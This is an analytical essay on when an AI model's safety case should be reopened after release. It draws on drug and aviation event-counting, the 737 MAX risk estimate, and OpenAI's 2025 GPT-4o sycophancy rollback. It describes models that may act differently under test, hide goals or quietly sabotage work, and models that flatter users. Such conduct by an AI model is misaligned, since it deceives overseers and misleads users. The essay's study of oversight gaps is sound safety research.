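# Reopening an AI model's safety case when misalignment causes no countable accident

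## Safety cases and surveillance after release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice formally in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries followed after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that obeying the design rules was enough to make a plant safe. In nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, regulators now commonly approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate.

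Developers of large AI models have begun to adopt safety cases. But a safety case records what people knew when they accepted it, and millions of people then use the model. Somebody has to notice if the case stops holding. Drug and aviation regulators notice problems largely by counting reported events. An AI model can go wrong without causing any such event, and it is then unclear what would oblige anyone to review the safety case.

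### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how safety cases would apply to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. It lists four components: the objectives the system must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, or the conditions under which the case is valid. The burden of proof lies with the developer, because the system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator bases its decision on it.

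Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, instead divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Together, the two accounts identify five things to look for in any safety case: a top claim, the sub-claims under it, the argument that connects them, the supporting evidence, and the assumptions that all of these depend on.

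Suppose a developer claims that "this model does not pursue hidden goals". Nobody can observe the absence of a hidden goal, so the developer breaks the claim into checkable sub-claims. The first is that testers gave the model chances to work against its instructions and it did not take them. The second is that researchers who inspected its internal computations found no sign of an undisclosed objective. The third is that monitoring software reads the model's actions in use and would raise an alarm early. The evidence consists of the test logs, the inspection report and the alarm records. The developer must also explain why this evidence supports the top-level claim. One possible argument is that a model that deceived the testers would still have to compute its real aim somewhere, and would sooner or later have to act on it.

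Each sub-claim rests on an assumption. The tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way under test as in use. The inspection is informative only if the method would have found a hidden goal had there been one, and the monitoring only if misbehaviour would appear in what the monitor reads. Buhl and colleagues doubted the first two assumptions in 2024, warning that models may change their behaviour strategically to pass evaluations and that developers did not understand the mechanisms inside their own models. The concern about tests remained in September 2026, when OpenAI advised developers to track whether their models recognise when they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

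Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI safety cases of this kind start too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of its makers' engineering decisions throughout development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. AI developers, by contrast, tend to present a model as safe because they examined the finished product and found nothing wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because, as Lee and colleagues point out, nobody designs a large model's behaviour line by line, and its abilities come to light only after training, so it has no design record like an engine's. But the objection does identify a weakness in these safety cases. If the main reason to believe a safety claim is that a search found no problems, the claim is only as reliable as the search, and anything people later learn about the quality of the search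 bears directly on the claim.

### How an accepted case stops holding

In safety engineering, a defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it stands, breaks a step in the argument. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, where the defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters (reasons to believe that the claim is false) from undercutting defeaters (reasons to doubt it).

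Evidence about hidden goals can either rebut a developer's claim that its model has none or undercut the support for that claim. Logs of the model quietly sabotaging its user's work would rebut the claim. Discovering that the model could tell tests from ordinary use would undercut it, because the model's good test results would no longer count for much, even though it might have no hidden goal. Misalignment that causes no visible accident will probably come to light, if at all, through undercutting evidence, so an authority that waits for an accident will probably miss it.

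Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building safety cases, deals with defeaters before release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under this method a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also recommends considering a "countercase", an argument that the top claim is false, because people building a case for a system tend to read the evidence in the system's favour. That bias seems unlikely to weaken once the product is on sale. Yet defeaters keep turning up after release, in audits and maintenance, as Gohar and colleagues stress. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore favours a standing process for investigating new ones quickly, starting with the most significant.

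A safety case can also lapse because circumstances no longer match its assumptions, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues' paper allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a set amount of further training. When those allowances run out, the developer must prepare a new case. A company that builds on another firm's model is in a worse position, since the supplier may update the model without notice, leaving the company running a model it hasn't assessed. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep measuring, after release, the figures the case relies on. If the case states a success rate for a refusal technique, for example, the developer should measure the rate in actual use.

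Reopening a safety case means no longer presuming that it holds and assessing it again. The model may stay in full service during the reassessment. Restricting the model, which means narrowing what it may do or who may use it, is a separate decision, and so is withdrawing it from use altogether. Confusing reopening with withdrawal discourages reassessment, because hardly anyone would reopen a case over a doubt alone if that meant switching off a product with millions of users.

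OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company reassessed and restricted a model after observing failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The failures occurred during limited internal use of the model for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. This case was easy in one respect, because OpenAI had seen the failures happen.

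The triggers for reassessing a model already on the market are less settled. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to outside customers. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most deployment settings. But these reviews do not by themselves prompt a reassessment of a model that has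 already been released to outside customers.

### Misalignment, lack of ability and misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A safety case concerns a stated use, so a narrower definition is more useful: a model is misaligned if it is disposed to act against what its developers or users intend.

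That definition depends mainly on the word propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Propensities also have to be measured differently. More ability can only help on an ordinary test, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. An assistant is useless if it never defers to its user, for example, and a flatterer if it always does. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore extends the standard statistical model of test scores. Each test item gets a lower bound *b*ₗ and an upper bound *b*ᵤ, and a system whose propensity is *θ* should succeed on the item when *b*ₗ ≤ *θ* ≤ *b*ᵤ, if nothing else about the system affects the result.

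Romero and colleagues wrote rubrics on this plan for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism, each on a scale from −3 to +3, and had one language model generate test items for them. A second model, which was not shown the intended bounds, estimated them for each item. Its estimates matched both bounds exactly for 30.5 per cent of the items and came within one level on both for 83.2 per cent. These results check the test items and do not estimate any AI system's propensities. Methods for measuring what models tend to do are still at an early stage.

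An assistant that gives a user the wrong dose for a medicine may lack ability, have been misused, or be misaligned. It lacks ability if it does not know the right dose. It has been misused if the user wanted a harmful dose in order to poison somebody and talked the assistant into supplying it. It is misaligned if it could have given the right answer but gave the one the user was hoping for. The answer may be worded the same way in all three cases, and a reader of the transcript may be unable to tell which it was.

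Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which claim that the model cannot cause serious harm even if it tries. These arguments stop holding as models improve. The developer must then argue either that the model will not use its dangerous abilities harmfully or that safeguards would stop it. The first is an argument about the model's propensity, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting such arguments.

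### When a harm becomes something to count

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety information about a product after its release. In AI governance, Bengio and colleagues use "post-deployment monitoring" for tracking a system's performance and impact and analysing user feedback, and "incident reporting" for documenting and sharing cases of failure or misuse. For drugs and aircraft, much of the work consists of counting reported events. A harm is counted only if one instance can be distinguished from the next, someone recognises it as harm, it can be traced to the product, and the person who notices it is likely to report it.

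An engine that fails in flight meets all four conditions. The failure has a time and a place, and the crew knows at once that something is wrong. Investigators can take the engine apart and read its maintenance record. The crew, the airline and the manufacturer all have reasons to report what happened, and usually a duty to do so.

Suppose an assistant slightly flatters its users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. To use invented figures, ten million people a week ask it about a plan, and its flattery leads one in a thousand of them to make a worse decision than they otherwise would have. That makes ten thousand worse decisions a week, none of which looks like an event. One person puts a little too much money into a shop, and another sends out a manuscript a draft too early. They do not recognise the harm because agreement feels like good service. If the shop fails, nobody can show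 that its owner would have decided differently after a franker answer. So nobody files a report, and the assistant's ratings may well go up.

Developers and researchers have framed AI safety cases in a way that makes this harm easy to leave out from the start. Buhl and colleagues illustrate "unacceptable risk" with a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A model could stay below that threshold while flattering everyone it talks to. Buhl and colleagues mention the diffuse effects of widespread use in a footnote, but set them aside because developers' frameworks concentrate on capabilities. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI limited the capabilities it tracks to those whose risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria exclude harm that is too faint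 to measure, as well as slow harm that can still be remedied.

Feakins and colleagues name sycophancy as a harm that definitions built around catastrophe omit, and they ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it has cost billions of dollars. The focus on catastrophe is reasonable, because a team with limited time should deal first with what could kill thousands. But if the accepted safety case contains no claim about sycophancy, evidence of sycophancy doesn't contradict anything in it, and someone has to add such a claim before the evidence can be a reason to reopen the case.

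A reported event also settles who has to act, because the report goes to someone whose job is to read it. OpenAI's September guidelines try to assign responsibility in a similar way for training. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, several senior managers should review each safety case, each with the power to veto the run, and the managers in charge of the run should answer for the case and for the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. But when a harm meets none of the four conditions, there is no alert to trigger a pause and no report for a regulator to file. Someone must therefore have the duty to look for such harms, and must know beforehand which findings, short of an accident, oblige them to reopen the case.

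## How drug and aviation regulators find faults from reported events

European law requires the European Medicines Agency, which coordinates drug safety in the EU, and national regulators to keep monitoring EudraVigilance, a shared database of suspected side effects, for signals. The agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is likely enough to be right to justify checking. Checking can start before anyone has shown that the medicine caused the event. A signal therefore works roughly as a trigger would for an AI model's safety case, because people must then re-examine an approved product, which usually stays on sale during the review.

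### Reporting and coding a suspected reaction

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm can report it to the national regulator or the manufacturer without proof. Whoever receives the report forwards it to EudraVigilance, within 15 days for a serious case and 90 days for any other. EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). They covered about 1.13 million individual cases, because one case can generate follow-up reports as the doctor learns more. European patients and consumers supplied about 6 per cent of the total.

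Staff then translate each reporter's words into a standard term, because a computer that counted the original words would treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different problems. Regulators use a medical dictionary called MedDRA, which arranges terms in levels, from broad groups of organs down to fine detail. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favours screening at the second finest level, because it has performed well at catching real reactions and avoiding false alarms. Under the addendum, two terms that analysts might merge count as synonyms if a person with a single patient in front of them, and no specialist's opinion, could not be expected to choose between them.

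Regulators can also receive the same case twice, for instance from a hospital and from the manufacturer. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency checked 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates and produced 106,666 merged reports. It also recoded 84,358 names of medicines and active substances. Much of drug surveillance is clerical work like this, and the statistics would be of little use without it.

### Screening the reports

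Reviewers cannot read nearly two million reports a year one at a time, so software flags the combinations of drug and event that deserve a closer look. The reports don't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts compare it with the other drugs in the same database.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the database holds 1,000 reports on one drug, 20 of which name liver injury. It holds another 100,000 reports on all other drugs, and 500 of those name liver injury. Analysts arrange the counts in a two-by-two table:

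| | Reports naming liver injury | Reports not naming it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the reports on the drug by its share of the reports on other drugs:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.020 ÷ 0.005 = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares, so it divides the reports that name the event by those that do not:

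ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = 1,990,000 / 490,000 ≈ 4.06

The two results are close because liver injury makes up a small share of the reports in both rows. Either can be read as comparing the number of reports received with the number expected if the drug had no connection with liver injury. In that case, about 0.5 per cent of the drug's 1,000 reports, or five, should name liver injury, but 20 do. *Signal Detection from Spontaneous Reports* describes how British, American and World Health Organization analysts all used some comparison of this kind by 2001, although they calculated it differently.

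Investigators need a cut-off to decide which ratios to follow up. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed requiring at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table depart from what they would be if drug and event were unrelated, and a value of 4 or more would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. The liver example gives about 43, well above the minimum. Evans and colleagues compared the drug with all drugs in the database, including the drug itself, which would lower the PRR in the example slightly, to 3.9.

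They tried the rule on Britain's Yellow Card reports, using the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. On further evaluation, 70 per cent were already known reactions, 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17 per cent, or about 80 signals, needed more investigation. It is reassuring that the rule detected so many known reactions, since it didn't use any prior knowledge of them. But these figures don't show how many real reactions the rule missed.

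A validation study in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue used a different cut-off, requiring at least three reports and a PRR whose lower 95 per cent confidence bound was above 1. In the liver example, the confidence interval is about 2.6 to 6.2. If the drug had only 150 reports, three of them for liver injury, the PRR would still be 4.0, but the lower bound would drop to about 1.3. Requiring the lower bound to be above 1 therefore makes a flag less likely when there are few reports.

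The best cut-off depends partly on how many staff are available to review flags. According to the European Medicines Agency's addendum, a cut-off that is too low gives reviewers an unmanageable number of flags, most of them false, and less time for the real ones, while one that is too high makes them find reactions late or never. The addendum warns against setting the cut-off for the lower bound above 1, because reviewers might then miss reactions that raise a patient's risk only modestly. It recommends controlling false alarms by requiring more reports before a reaction is flagged, rather than by raising that cut-off. That choice matters for any product that does a little harm to many people, because such a product is unlikely to produce a high ratio.

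### Why a ratio of reports is not a risk

A PRR of 4 does not mean that people who take the drug are four times as likely to suffer liver injury. Calculating a risk requires the number of people who took the drug and the number harmed, and the database contains neither. The 1,000 reports could come from ten thousand patients or ten million, and the table would be the same.

The ratio can also change when the danger stays the same. Suppose the drug causes a harmless rash and patients send in another 1,000 reports about it. Liver injury then makes up 20 of 2,000 reports, and the PRR falls from 4.0 to 2.0 although the risk of liver injury hasn't changed. Suppose instead that another drug in the database is well known for causing liver injury and adds 1,500 reports of it to the comparison row. The PRR falls to about 1.0, and the screen no longer flags the first drug. Drug-safety specialists call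 this masking. After the pandemic, European regulators had to examine whether the large number of reports connected with COVID-19 had masked other problems.

Publicity can also increase the number of reports. A television programme about a drug's effects on the liver may lead doctors to report cases they otherwise would not have. The addendum lists unfounded safety scares, rapid sales growth and seasonal vaccination among the reasons reports on a product can rise without any new danger.

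A high ratio is still a fair guide to where reviewers should look first, which is all the screening has to provide. According to the addendum, studies that compared PRR-like measures with properly measured relative risks found a correlation between them.

### Reviewing a signal and acting on it

People with medical training then check whether the reaction already appears in the product's leaflet. Next, they read the individual cases to see whether the reaction began at a plausible time after the first dose, stopped when the patient stopped the drug, returned when the patient restarted it, and worsened at higher doses, and whether something else could explain it. They also consider whether any known biological mechanism would produce the reaction, how serious it is, and how many patients take the drug. The European Medicines Agency's guideline calls this validation. A validated signal goes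 to a nominated expert or a lead country, who has 30 days to decide whether to confirm it. Confirmation sends the signal to the agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee but does not establish that the drug caused the reaction.

Most potential signals are closed before they reach the committee. The European Medicines Agency reports that its staff examined 1,201 in 2025, 68 per cent of them from screening EudraVigilance and 27 per cent from the scientific literature. Staff closed 894 and passed 33 to the committee, and the rest were still under observation or review at the end of the year. National regulators passed on another 27, so the committee dealt with 60. It recommended new wording in the product information for 26 and ordinary monitoring for 12, and had not finished work on 21. The remaining one, which concerned elderly people hospitalised after a live chikungunya vaccine,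 led to a formal review of the product.

The list of signals includes grave conditions, but also eyelash growth in patients on a lung cancer drug and skin reactions around tattoos in patients on certain other cancer drugs. The system can evidently catch mild effects as well as severe ones. A patient or doctor could notice and name every effect on the list.

The guideline allows regulators to take protective measures before the formal assessment finishes, and a company that learns of an urgent problem must notify the authorities within three working days.

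### The reactions nobody reports

Doctors and patients report only a small share of adverse drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94 per cent had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. For serious reactions, the median share that went unreported was 80 per cent in five general-practice studies and 95 per cent in five hospital studies.

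The wide range of these estimates is as much of a problem as their size. The 20 liver reports in the example would stand for about 110 actual cases if under-reporting were 82 per cent, about 330 at 94 per cent, and 1,000 at 98 per cent. No one could tell from the 20 reports alone which of these figures is right.

The screening still works when events are under-reported, as long as the under-reporting is even across drugs and reactions. If doctors report 6 per cent of all events, each cell of the table shrinks in the same proportion and the PRR stays at 4.0. The method fails when people overlook one particular reaction to one particular drug, because then only the first cell shrinks. This is most likely when the reaction resembles a common illness, and some serious drug harms did not show up in the reports for that reason.

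Reporting also depends on the people who do it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong relation between under-reporting and what health professionals know and think about reporting. Manufacturers have a legal duty to report, but they also have a product to sell. In a pilot scheme from 2018 to 2025, companies searched EudraVigilance for signals on selected substances and submitted 61 notifications. Regulators accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one, according to the European Medicines Agency. That is a low yield, but it doesn't prove that the companies were reluctant to look, because regulators were screening the same data and may have found the signals first.

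### What aviation counts besides crashes

Airline crashes are so rare that a regulator who waited for crashes would learn very slowly. Aviation authorities therefore collect reports of less serious problems, in three main ways.

The law requires some of these reports. Airlines in the United States must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about specified failures and defects, such as fires and in-flight engine shutdowns, and manufacturers must report dangerous defects in their products. European law requires pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers, among others, to report occurrences that could endanger an aircraft. An engineer who finds a cracked bracket can usually give the aircraft's registration and the part number, so the regulator can find every other aircraft with the same part.

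Mandatory reporting is less good at revealing people's own mistakes. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs above the assigned altitude, but no other aircraft is near. The pilot has good reason to keep quiet. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) addresses this by having NASA, rather than the FAA, collect the reports. NASA has run the system for the FAA since 1976, and it removes details that identify the reporter before sharing a report. The FAA generally does not use the reports for enforcement, and it will waive the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of ASRS reports on a problem does not measure how often it occurs. But the reports contain explanations from people who were there, which instruments would not have recorded.

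Flight-data monitoring detects events without anyone having to decide to report them. An airliner records its speed, height, rate of descent and many other quantities throughout a flight. Airlines run these records through software that looks for values beyond set limits. The software is often used to find unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or descending too steeply. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, and the passengers may notice nothing.

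An unstable approach is a precursor, an observable condition that tends to come before harm and can be counted when harm cannot. Because the airline also knows how many landings it made, it can calculate a true rate, which drug regulators can rarely get from reports. In another invented example, it might find 12 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings at one airport and three per 1,000 elsewhere. It can then change its procedures at that airport without waiting for an accident.

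### The risk estimate for the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA told airlines to make pilots aware of the procedure for recovering from this kind of movement, but FlightGlobal reported that the directive did not mention MCAS.

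The FAA then used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many more crashes to expect. The agency relies on TARAM to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). To estimate exposure, the analysts assumed that 4,800 of the aircraft would fly over the life of the programme. To estimate the chance that the fault would end in disaster, they assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds amid the alarms, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In their analysis, dated 3 December 2018, they estimated about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. That is one every two or three years, according to The Columbian's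 *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

The forecast depends heavily on the figure of 99 in 100. If the forecast was a simple product of its factors, 15 accidents at a failure rate of 1 per cent imply about 1,500 occasions on which a crew would have to save the aircraft. On that basis, had the analysts assumed that 5 per cent of crews would fail, they would have forecast 75 accidents. There was already some reason to doubt the assumption. The House Transportation Committee found in its final report on the aircraft that Boeing held test data in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he had not known of this test.

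The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software due by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the meantime, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA completed another TARAM estimate on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day.

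Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" on passengers' safety. The agency replied that it had used the December analysis to validate its directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Its administrator told CNBC that the FAA had done the analysis to decide how quickly Boeing must fix the software. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process.

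The FAA's position had some merit. The forecast covered the whole life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were flying, so the estimated danger during a few months of repairs was much smaller than the headline figure. But the estimate depended on the untested assumption about crews. The National Academies later found that the FAA compared TARAM results with its risk thresholds without fully considering how uncertain the results were, and recommended that it write a protocol for doing so within 18 months.

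The FAA had in effect reopened the aircraft's safety case soon after the first crash. It had found the probable cause, ordered that pilots be warned and decided that the design must change. The dispute is about what restrictions it should have imposed while that work went on. A count of accidents could not settle this, because there had been only one. The decision depended on a model of how the fault led to a crash, and on how much to trust the least reliable number in that model.

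### What event counting needs

Drug and aviation surveillance differ a good deal, but both depend on the same four things.

| Requirement | Medicines | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| A shared vocabulary of events | MedDRA terms | Categories of defect and occurrence, and numerical limits for flight data |
| A comparison group or known exposure | Reports on other drugs, or estimates of patients treated | Numbers of aircraft, flights and landings |
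| A traceable product | The name of the medicine and its active substance | The aircraft type, registration and part number |
| Reporters who gain or lose little by reporting | Doctors and patients, who have no stake in sales | Crews with protection from penalties, and automatic recorders |

The requirements depend on one another. If 20 doctors report the same injury under ten terms, with two reports per term, no term reaches the minimum of three and the screen does not flag the injury. If they use the same term but there is nothing to compare the count with, the 20 reports may be no more than the background rate, the number of such injuries that would have occurred without the drug. A patient who takes six medicines may have a recognisable reaction that nobody can attribute to one of them.

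Airlines act on unstable approaches that hurt nobody, rather than waiting for crashes. This is much closer to what a developer would need for a model whose harms don't show up as accidents. Aviation can do this because it understands the physical causes. An aircraft that lands too fast needs more runway to stop, and an engineer can calculate how much more before any aircraft has run off the end. Each unstable approach is therefore evidence about a known way that accidents happen.

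The MAX estimate also depended on a route of that kind, from the sensor to the software to the tail of the aircraft. The least certain step was what pilots would do in ten seconds of confusion. A forecast of the harm from a misaligned AI model would consist almost entirely of steps that depend on behaviour, since it would have to predict how the model behaves, how its users respond, and what they then do differently. Developers can count how often a model flatters its users, but they have no equivalent of the braking-distance calculation for converting that count into an expected number of ruined plans.

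## Sorting a model's possible harms by whether anyone could count them

Anyone responsible for an accepted safety case can start by listing the harms it rules out and asking whether a count of reported events could ever reveal each one. They can test this by trying to fill in an incident report for each harm in advance, including what happened and when, why it was harmful, which product caused it, and who is reporting it. If nobody could supply one of these details, one of the four conditions for a countable event fails.

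Some harms are easy to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Such a company knows what it lost and which tool deleted it, and has good reason to complain. If a safety case claims that a model will not destroy its users' files, it makes sense to count reports of destroyed files.

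Most harms that nobody could count are of four types. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly that no single instance stands out. Delayed harm appears long after the use that caused it. Hard-to-attribute harm happens through someone else's decision. Concealed harm comes from behaviour that the model hides. One behaviour can cause more than one type of harm. Flattery, for example, does diffuse harm, some of which may also be delayed.

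### Diffuse harm and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update got past the company's checks.

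OpenAI uses several reward signals to rate a model's responses during reinforcement learning. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

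Most of the checks before launch gave good results. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's (an A/B test), and these users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems.

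The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

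That was fast, but the problem was unusually easy to see. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that users complained online, and that OpenAI noticed because so many of them had the same complaint. Some posts showed ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues call sycophancy a "virality-friendly" problem, because it seemed to affect every kind of user and made for funny or alarming posts. A smaller increase in flattery would have produced fewer striking examples. A gradual increase over several updates would have given users no sudden change to notice.

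OpenAI also withdrew the update without counting anyone it had harmed. It did not have to show that a particular person had made a worse decision, because the behaviour was visible in the model's answers. The main opportunity with diffuse harm is that people can often observe the behaviour even when they cannot observe the damage. User ratings are a poor substitute for examining the answers, since in this case they favoured the harmful version and had probably helped to create it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches. It also said it would block a launch if indirect measures or testers' impressions pointed to problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good.

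### Delayed harm

Some harms build up over many conversations. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) observes that reviewers cannot necessarily flag any single output as wrong in such cases, because the harm comes from gradual exposure. Users would also have no particular answer to report.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues looked for such effects over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group that used none of them. People who talked to the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people.

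This is modest evidence because the difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small, and the team had planned this measure as exploratory. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group also became more inclined to seek advice from the AI relative to friends and family. But that shift appeared early and persisted, so it does not show a slow build-up. The feeling of being understood by the AI did grow over the three weeks, and faster in the sycophantic group.

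Even if the effect on satisfaction is real, people are unlikely to report it. A person can't feel a drop of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers found it only by comparing groups. The people affected may also be content with the product. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

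Harm can take much longer than three weeks to appear. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists for a year after their hospitals adopted an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15 per cent faster, and the staff reported more confidence. But after a few months, some said their intuition was "rusting" and that they approved plans too quickly.

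This loss of skill is not misalignment. The study gives no sign that the tool acted against its developers' or users' intentions, and people could lose skills by relying on a tool that works as intended. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and observed work sessions with 42 staff, not from tests of their unaided skill. The case is useful here only because it shows how a harm could develop for months while the usual performance figures improve.

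Delay also makes harm harder to trace. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch. Someone who noticed a harm after a year of use would have talked to several versions of the model, and nobody could easily tell which version caused the harm or which safety case to reopen.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety work neglects harms that build up gradually, for reasons that have little to do with how serious they are. They call this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. A dangerous answer leaves a record that engineers can reproduce and assign to a team. To detect a gradual change in a user's judgement, researchers need a baseline, months of observation and an agreed definition of what would count as worse. An organisation that judges safety only by what it can easily count will therefore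 overlook the gradual change. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable response in a sample of its outputs.

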